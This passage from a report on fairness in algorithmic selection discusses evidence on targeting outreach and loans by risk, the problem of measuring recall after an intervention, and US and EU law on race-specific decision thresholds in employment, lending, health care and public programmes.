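People in the two lower tiers also used more services, but the effects on arrests, bookings and days in jail were small and inconsistent. Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that outreach was most effective for people at the highest risk. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly good for service use but only suggestive for jail.

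The pandemic made the trial harder to interpret. Monthly bookings fell by about 40%, and the team replaced its home visits with letters. The estimated reduction in bookings was 5.4 points for people who entered the trial before October 2019 and 1.7 points for those who entered later, and chance could explain either figure.

### What the trial implies for swapping places

If outreach works best for the people at highest risk, giving some of their places to lower-risk people should prevent fewer bookings. The shortfall is the number of places reassigned times the difference in how many bookings outreach prevents per person, on average, between those who lose places and those who gain them.

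Suppose the county has 500 places, as in the four-programme study, and outreach lowers the chance of a booking by 3.7 points for everyone originally selected, preventing about 18 bookings a year. Suppose also that equal recall requires replacing 50 of these people with others whose risk is 10 points lower. The programme then selects five fewer people who would return, which lowers precision by one point. If outreach prevents the same share of returns among the newcomers, about 7%, the swaps reduce the number of bookings prevented by less than half a booking a year. If outreach does nothing for the newcomers, the reduction is about two bookings a year.

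Either loss is too small to matter much and far too small for a trial of this size to detect. The loss would be serious if the county had to swap hundreds of people, or if outreach had a large effect on those who lost their places and almost none on those who gained them.

The trial cannot show which of these assumptions about the newcomers is right. It compared people near the top of the ranking with people in the middle fifth, ranked roughly 3,200 to 4,800 out of 8,000. Most swaps would involve people ranked in between, whom the trial hardly studied. It also does not report effects separately by race. If outreach worked better for the group that gained places, the swaps could prevent more bookings.

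Evidence from other programmes is also mixed. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five randomized trials of grants to poor families, job training, smaller school classes and two medical treatments. People at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but not in the job training trial, and the estimates were very uncertain. Selecting people by their predicted benefit was clearly better than selecting them by risk only in the trial of smaller classes. When the researchers simulated much more accurate predictions of benefit, selecting by benefit was better in all five.

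An agency can therefore argue more confidently that a single threshold is the best way to find cases than that it is the best way to prevent them.

### How a lower lending threshold can help or harm

A loan can leave the borrower worse off, unlike an offer of outreach. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens to a group's credit scores after a lender lowers its threshold to meet a fairness rule.

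They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone with probability *p* of repaying, the expected change is:

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan needs *p* to be at least 80%. It therefore turns away people with *p* between two-thirds and 80%, who could expect to gain from a loan.

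Suppose a group has 500 members, with 100 at each of five probabilities of repaying a loan. The table shows what happens as the lender approves people with lower and lower probabilities.

| Lowest chance of repaying that the lender accepts | Average change for those just added | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +41 | +8 |
| 75% | +19 | +12 |
| 65% | −4 | +11 |
| 55% | −26 | +6 |
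| 45% | −49 | −4 |

With a single threshold at 80%, the lender approves only the people in the first row, and the group's average score rises by 8 points. Lowering the threshold to 75% makes the group better off. Somewhere between 65% and 55%, the group does only as well as it would have under the single threshold. At 55%, the average still rises, but by less than 8 points. At 45%, losses from default outweigh the gains and the average falls.

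A rule such as equal recall can produce any outcome on this list because it doesn't account for what happens to borrowers afterwards. It is most likely to cause too much lending to the disadvantaged group when that group is small. The lender can close the gap in recall by raising the larger group's threshold or lowering the smaller group's, and it has more reason to lower the smaller group's because mistakes there cost it less. Equal recall can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if that group has a lower approval rate but already has higher recall, as it might when its members' chances of repaying vary widely.

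Liu and colleagues then used the same American credit scores as Hardt and colleagues. When a default cost the lender four times what a good loan earned, approving equal shares of Black and white applicants lowered the average score of Black people. Equal recall did not lower it and had nearly the same effect on their scores as a single threshold. When a default cost ten times what a good loan earned, neither rule lowered the average, because the lender was already so cautious.

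A lower threshold is more likely to help if the lender has underestimated a group's ability to repay. If the lender can predict how loans will affect borrowers, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that improves the group's scores most for an acceptable loss of profit. This would avoid lending to people who are likely to be harmed.

### Later work on lending

The model follows borrowers through one round of loans. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines how the lender fares when the same people apply again. A borrower just below the lender's usual threshold may repay, return with a higher score and become a profitable customer. Lending to more people in the disadvantaged group can therefore reduce the lender's later losses.

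In a simulation with the same credit data, this happened when the lender gave some weight to the rejection rate of the worse-off group. When repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points, lowering the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 reduced later losses, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. When the lender instead tried to equalize rejection rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, and losing good white borrowers outweighed the gain. These results suggest that adding loans is better for the lender than redistributing them, though the simulation did not test equal recall.

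Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's decisions could become more accurate because borrowers were worse off. In one simulation, loans to risky applicants led to defaults that lowered their scores, and the lender then correctly rejected those applicants.

These results come from simulations with assumed gains and losses. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), another simulation study, found that gaps in credit scores persisted even under models that met fairness rules. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a way to limit harm without knowing in advance how loans affect people, but the lender must first collect data on how past applicants fared.

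### Measuring recall once a programme is running

When an agency's help works, it also changes the records the agency uses to check its model. Someone who would have returned to jail but stayed out because of outreach looks like a false positive.

Suppose a programme selects a share *r* of a group's cases and prevents a share *e* of those it selects. The recorded recall is then:

*r*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *er*)

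If the programme selects 40% of cases in each of two groups, true recall is 40% in both. But cases that help prevents are missing from the records. If help prevents half of the selected cases in the first group and a quarter in the second, recorded recall is 25% in the first and 33% in the second. If help always worked, recorded recall would be zero. An agency that tried to equalise recall using the 25% and 33% figures would lower the threshold for the first group and create a gap in true recall.

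In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler and colleagues propose defining recall by what would have happened without help. They found that methods for equalizing recorded error rates can widen the gaps between groups in these "counterfactual" rates. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) presents a way to adjust predictions to equalize the counterfactual rates.

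An agency can estimate these rates by comparing people it helped with similar people it did not. The records must include everything that affected both the choice of whom to help and the outcome. Some people at each level of risk must also have gone without help. A strict threshold prevents this, because everyone above it gets help.

The same problem affects the scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of them become ill. A model retrained on their records would wrongly score similar women as low risk, and doctors might then stop giving them aspirin.

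They propose withholding the score from a random group of people, who receive ordinary care, and retraining the model on their outcomes. People who had a score but received no treatment can't replace this group, because most of them had low scores. People in the random group may miss out on help, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) also warns. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, everyone eventually gets worse predictions. They show that with a group of the right size, the total harm grows more slowly than the population. If the population is eight times as large, the total harm is about four times as large.

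A comparison group is easier to justify when places are limited. Johnson County's team could contact only 100 people a month, so the trial did not reduce the number who got help, although some places went to people at lower risk.

The comparison group also has to be large enough to measure recall by race. Suppose 600 of its 4,000 people return to jail, and 66 of those 600 are Hispanic. If the model would have selected 7% of those 66, it would have selected four or five people, which is too few to set a separate threshold.

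An agency may instead want to know what share of the people who would benefit from help get it. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove that even a randomized trial generally cannot measure this share. Suppose that in a trial, 50% of people find work without job training and 60% find work with it. The training may have helped 10% and harmed nobody, or helped 30% and harmed 20%.

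If the agency can assume that help never does harm, the calculation becomes possible:

recall among those who would benefit = (share selected × average effect among those selected) / average effect in the whole group

For example, if outreach would keep 50 members of a group out of jail, and 15 of those 50 are selected, this recall is 30%. Kallus and Zhou intend the measure mainly to flag differences between groups for further investigation, though an agency could also use it to set group-specific thresholds.

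## Whether the law allows thresholds that differ by race

In the United States, employers may not use race-specific thresholds on employment tests, and lenders may not use them in ordinary credit scoring. A public body may use one only if the threshold passes a legal test that very few racial classifications pass. European Union law is more permissive of measures that compensate a disadvantaged group, but it probably does not allow an automatic preference by race.

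American law recognises two kinds of discrimination, which the Supreme Court (2009) explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about promotion exams for firefighters. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that ignores race but disproportionately disadvantages one racial group without sufficient justification. Some statutes forbid only disparate treatment.

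An agency can remove disparate impact by creating disparate treatment. In the 240-place programme, a single threshold selects 18% of group A and 4% of group B. Federal agencies that enforce employment law generally see evidence of disparate impact when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, and here the ratio is about 21%. Thresholds that equalize recall would raise it to 89%, but 70 people would lose their places because they belong to group A, which is disparate treatment. Equalizing recall may still not satisfy the 80% rule if the groups' base rates are far apart, because the rule compares selection rates.

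### Public programmes and strict scrutiny

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds state and local bodies, including the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 imposes much the same limit on private organisations that accept federal money.

Courts apply strict scrutiny when a public body gives people different benefits or burdens because of race, even if the aim is to help a minority. The body must show that it has a compelling interest and that it uses race no more than that interest requires. A rule that merely affects racial groups differently does not face this test. The Congressional Research Service (2023) gives the example of a benefit based on income, for which members of one racial group might qualify less often.

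A race-specific threshold would almost certainly face strict scrutiny, because officials must know a person's race to decide whether they get a place. Until 2023, a university could argue that it needed to consider race to build a diverse student body, an interest the Supreme Court had accepted in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority objected that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point.

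An agency seeking equal recall would be able to answer some of these objections better than the universities did, because it can measure the gap in recall and stop adjusting when a single threshold no longer produces one. But the objection about counting race against people still applies fully when places are limited. The majority called college admissions "zero-sum", and the 240-place programme is zero-sum in the same way. The Los Angeles option of 218 plans would take nobody's existing place, but it would still use race to decide who got the extra ones.

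The majority also criticised the universities' racial categories, such as "Hispanic", as too broad or poorly defined. The Los Angeles office's single field for race and ethnicity would be open to the same criticism.

### What could still count as a compelling interest

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 case about voting districts, the Supreme Court majority found "only two compelling interests" in its precedents that could satisfy strict scrutiny. They are preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons and remedying past discrimination. The National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* quotes the Court as limiting the second to "specific, identified instances" of discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

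Remedying past discrimination is the more plausible basis for a race-specific threshold, but unequal recall would not establish that there was discrimination to remedy. An accurate score can produce unequal recall even when nobody has discriminated, because the groups have different distributions of risk. In *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Court rejected a racial quota in city contracting that rested on a general claim of past discrimination. A public body needs a strong basis in evidence for believing that a remedy is necessary.

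Suppose an agency discovers that its own staff illegally turned away applicants from group B for ten years. Few of those applicants have service records, so the model gives them low scores. The agency could present a lower threshold for group B as a remedy. It would still have to explain why it could not invite the rejected applicants to apply again or collect the missing information, since either remedy would reach the victims more directly. It would also need to gather its evidence before adopting the threshold. When courts review legislation, they generally disregard evidence that was not before the legislators, according to the Congressional Research Service.

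The Los Angeles office would have found race-specific thresholds especially hard to defend. Equal recall would have moved plans to Hispanic people, so the office would have needed evidence of unlawful discrimination against them in particular. It would also have had to justify placing part of the burden on Black defendants.

An agency might also argue, by analogy to *Callais*, that it needs separate thresholds to comply with a law against disparate impact. It would have to identify a law that really required race-specific thresholds, and no major federal discrimination statute clearly does. As FindLaw explains, the majority in *Callais* confirmed that complying with the Voting Rights Act can be a compelling interest, which the Court had only assumed for decades. But the Court also narrowed what the Act requires and struck down Louisiana's map because the Act had not required it.

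### Whether better accuracy is a defence

When a score is miscalibrated, different thresholds can hold people of different races to the same level of actual risk. This is a much better argument for considering race than equal recall is, because it relies on equal treatment. Legally, however, the agency is still classifying people by race, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether correcting a risk score justifies that.

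Cases about punitive uses suggest that courts would be cautious. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a COMPAS score that used sex, partly because sex made it more accurate. But courts review classifications by sex less strictly than those by race, and the defendant had not brought an equal protection claim. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court condemned expert testimony that a defendant facing the death penalty was more likely to be violent because he was Black. A court would probably be more receptive to a correction that brought people medical care, but it would still want to know why the agency could not measure the underlying cause.

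### Race-norming and the ban of 1991

Congress has dealt with race-specific thresholds directly in employment law. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service encouraged local job offices to use an aptitude test when referring applicants to employers. To keep the test from shutting out minority applicants, the Service converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). Critics called this race-norming. For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a percentile score of 70, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. The two ranked equally for referral, and employers saw only the percentile. Any threshold on the percentiles was therefore a race-specific threshold on the raw scores.

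A committee of the National Academies reviewed the practice and illustrated the dispute with a study of employed carpenters. The committee set arbitrary thresholds for passing the test and for doing the job well.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the study | 91 | 45 |
| Good workers | 71 | 16 |
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 |
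| Recall | 85% | 50% |
| Precision | 87% | 62% |

The test favoured Black carpenters when judged by precision, because those who passed were less likely to be good workers than white carpenters who passed. It was unfair to Black carpenters when judged by recall, because half of the good ones failed. The committee called these standards predictive fairness and performance fairness, and recognised that a test can rarely meet both. The COMPAS dispute took the same form almost thirty years later.

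The committee decided that lower-scoring groups should not bear most of the test's errors. Test scores correlated only modestly with supervisors' ratings, at about 0.30 on average, so many people with low scores could have done the work. The committee recommended that some kind of score adjustment continue. It also worried about the legal position, about employers who might assume that equal percentiles meant equal raw scores, and about applicants who might claim minority status only at the job office. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered the practice intentional discrimination.

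In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned the kind of score adjustments Reynolds opposed. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), an employer choosing among applicants may not change their scores on employment-related tests because of race, set "different cutoff scores" for different races, or otherwise alter the results by race. The ban also covers colour, religion, sex and national origin.

The ban has no exception for employers that want to equalize recall or correct a miscalibrated score. In the carpenters' study, the test overestimated how well Black carpenters would perform. Recalibrating it by race would have lowered their scores, which would also be illegal. The statute therefore doesn't support accepting race as a model input while rejecting race-specific thresholds, because it bars employers from using either method to change test results.

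It is less clear what counts as an employment-related test. A written exam plainly does, and a model that ranks applicants by their CVs serves the same purpose, but the applicants do not take anything that most people would call a test. Even if the ban did not cover such a model, the employer would still be subject to the general rule against disparate treatment, under which race may not be even one motivating factor in an employment decision, except where the statute provides otherwise. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that people from majority groups can bring disparate-treatment claims without meeting a higher standard of proof.

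Employers can still treat small differences in scores as meaningless. In 2001, a federal appeals court allowed Chicago's fire department to group nearby exam scores into bands and treat everyone in a band as equal. Banding resembles a lottery among people whose estimated risks are too close for a model to separate reliably. But the court warned that adopting bands to make Black applicants' scores look higher would be race-norming.

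### The New Haven firefighters

*Ricci* arose when New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant in its fire department.

| Pass rate | Captain | Lieutenant |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates | 64% | 58.1% |
| Black candidates | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Hispanic candidates | 37.5% | 20% |

The city could choose only among the three highest-ranked candidates for each post, so it could not have considered any Black candidate for the vacancies it then had. It threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact claim, and firefighters who had done well sued.

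The Supreme Court ruled for them. The majority held that the city had made a decision because of race, however good its intentions, and that fear of a lawsuit could not justify it. To make such a decision, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven's exams had produced large racial differences in pass rates, but the city did not have enough evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good and less harmful alternative.

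The majority connected this rule to the 1991 ban, reasoning that an employer that may not rescore a test by race also may not take the larger step of discarding the test to get a better racial mix, unless it has that strong basis. The majority also gave weight to the candidates' expectations, since some had spent much time and money preparing for an exam whose rules they knew.

But the majority said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It also left open whether avoiding disparate impact could ever justify race-based treatment under the Constitution.

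### Designing a rule and undoing its results

Legal scholars disagree about what this means for algorithms. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that an agency that adjusts a model's results after finding a racial disparity is in much the same position as New Haven. They conclude that building fairness into a model before using it is safer.

Kim replied in the same year that *Ricci* is a narrower decision. In her view, New Haven lost because it took something from identifiable people who had relied on the exam, whereas an employer that audits a model and changes it for future applicants takes nothing from anyone. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, likewise argues that the law allows some consideration of race in designing a model. Hellman adds that courts do not treat every use of race as disparate treatment. She suggests that a designer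 might use race to determine which other traits predict an outcome well for each racial group.

Suppose an employer runs a hiring model, finds that it selected very few Hispanic applicants, and replaces some of the people selected. That is close to what happened in *Ricci*. If the employer instead retrains the model without a misleading input and uses the new version next year, it has a good answer to a *Ricci* claim, because the next applicants don't expect it to keep the old model.

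Timing matters less for race-specific thresholds. Even if an agency announces them a year in advance, so that nobody relies on a single threshold, it will still consult each applicant's race when it decides. In hiring, the 1991 ban applies no matter when the employer sets the thresholds. The distinction between design and results therefore protects audits, better data and changes to a model much more reliably than it protects thresholds that differ by race.

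After the 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions*, any of these scholars' arguments that relied on diversity as a compelling interest lost most of their force. Kim's main argument is that many race-aware design choices are not discrimination, so they need no special justification. The ruling did not settle whether such choices are discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard and the University of North Carolina* points out that nobody in those cases disputed that the universities were making decisions based on race.

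Later rulings give Kim's argument some support. In cases from Virginia and Massachusetts, federal appeals courts upheld selective public schools' admissions rules that did not consider any applicant's race but were adopted partly to admit a wider range of students. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. By analogy, an agency that chooses the model with the smallest recall gap from several equally accurate ones has a stronger legal defense than one that gives each race its own threshold. The Court could still decide that a racial purpose alone triggers strict scrutiny.

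Bent also relies on two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, that let employers adopt voluntary plans to correct marked imbalances in jobs from which they had traditionally excluded a group. The Court has not overruled these decisions, but the reasoning of its 2023 ruling makes them less secure. They also cannot easily override the specific ban on race-based test scores.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

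Gottfredson argues in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that employers often cannot avoid disparate impact without illegal racial preference. As long as racial groups differ in job-related skills, even a test that predicts job performance equally well for everyone will have a disparate impact. Her argument resembles the theorems about calibration and error rates, but she overlooks that employers can sometimes find another selection method that works as well and excludes fewer people. An employer that refuses to adopt such a method can be liable under the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

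An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds.

The executive order cannot repeal the employment statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact. The retreat matters more where liability comes from regulations, because an agency can keep a single threshold with less risk of a federal complaint about unequal selection.

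If anything, the retreat from disparate-impact liability makes race-specific thresholds harder to defend. Under *Ricci*, an employer that takes race into account to avoid disparate impact must show a strong basis for expecting liability. Where that liability no longer exists, the employer loses this defence but is still barred from disparate treatment.

### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race in any part of a credit transaction. The official commentary on Regulation B, the main interpretation of the Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, lets a credit scoring system use age in some circumstances but does not let it use race. A lender that approved Black applicants at a lower score than white applicants to equalize recall would be treating applicants differently on a prohibited basis. Hardt and colleagues' best-known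 example of equal opportunity would therefore be illegal for an ordinary American lender if the groups were racial.

Until July 2026, special purpose credit programmes gave lenders one possible way around this. The Act allows these programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. A for-profit lender could limit one to people of a particular race if it had a written plan and met other conditions, in effect offering them a lower threshold. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for them. This particular ban does not cover programmes run by non-profit organisations or expressly authorised by federal or state law, though government programmes must also satisfy the Constitution.

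The same rule removed the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate-impact liability. The CFPB argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and contains no wording about the effects of a lender's practices. It also fears that such liability encourages lenders to pay attention to race. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider effects. By the CFPB's own account, most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal were against it.

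The rule also affects race-blind methods. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion can still be disparate treatment if a lender uses it as a proxy to help or harm people of a particular race. Meursault and colleagues tested a lower threshold for people in lower-income neighbourhoods. A lender might defend that as a policy about income, but it could be breaking the rule, even without recording anyone's race, if it chose those neighbourhoods because many Black people lived there and it wanted to approve more Black applicants.

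The changes took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organisations had sued in May to overturn them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the judge's timetable for written arguments runs to 12 January 2027. Lenders must follow the new version in the meantime. Mortgage lenders can also face claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 does cover disparate impact.

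### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

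HHS required hospitals to examine how their tools use race but did not ban race as an input outright. A hospital could keep a tool that includes race if it had good clinical reasons. Doing so would still carry some legal risk, because Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, the statute that applied to Harvard.

A hospital that screens Asian patients for diabetes at a lower body mass index than other patients can reasonably argue that this is accurate medical care, though a court might still call it a racial classification. Separate risk thresholds that equalize recall would be much harder to defend, because the hospital would be refusing some Asian patients a test that it expected to benefit them.

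Some of the repairs described earlier avoid the problem. For example, a hospital can change what the algorithm predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, without using any patient's race to decide who gets extra care.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, so the ruling does not affect the duties concerning race. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) reports HHS's June 2026 announcement that it would not enforce those parts.

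### Positive action in the European Union

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment, education, health care, social protection, and goods and services. It distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination by race has no such general defence.

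However, the directive allows member states to adopt measures, called positive action, that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has developed the limits of positive action mainly in cases about sex discrimination, most of which concern public employers.

- In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men.
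- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because an employer could depart from it for reasons specific to a male candidate.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one.

A fixed race-specific threshold looks most like the rules that the Court rejected, because it operates automatically and can select someone at lower risk over someone at higher risk. An agency would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge if it considered race only when choosing between people with nearly the same risk and let officials weigh individual circumstances.

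The Court has been more permissive when the benefit is an opportunity rather than a job. In *Badeck* (2000), it allowed a German state to reserve at least half of certain training places for women. In *Lommers* (2002), it let a Dutch ministry reserve subsidised nursery places mainly for female staff, provided that men who cared for children alone had access on the same terms. An assistive programme is more like a training or nursery place than a promotion. But refusing help to a person at high risk may be worse than refusing a nursery place, and the Court might apply stricter limits to preferences based on race.

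Greater accuracy would probably not be a sufficient defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices based on reliable statistics. An agency that recalibrated a score by ethnicity would need to present the change as positive action, or show that people of different ethnicities with the same score were not in a comparable situation.

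### Permission to measure by race

Under both legal systems, an organisation has much more freedom to study racial differences than to decide cases by race. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting racial data in the United States rarely raises an equal protection problem, because collection alone gives nobody a benefit or a burden. Employers also need such data to find out whether a test has a disparate impact. Regulation B generally bars lenders from using racial information in credit decisions but lets them use some of it to test their own compliance.

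An agency can therefore usually calculate recall for each racial group even where it could not lawfully set a separate threshold for each one. It can use the results to look for missing records, compare models or choose a better outcome to predict, without making decisions about later applicants depend on their race.

In the EU, racial data receives special protection, so even using it to measure bias requires a legal basis. The AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, grew out of a European Commission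 proposal to extend this permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk.

Race-specific thresholds correct a gap in recall, so the word "correct" might cover them, but they are hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data when the correction is complete. An agency using them needs to know the race of every new applicant for as long as the thresholds differ. The permission is also an exception to data protection rules, not to the Racial Equality Directive. An agency that may lawfully hold racial data to test its model therefore still needs a separate justification, such as positive action, before using that data to decide who gets a place.
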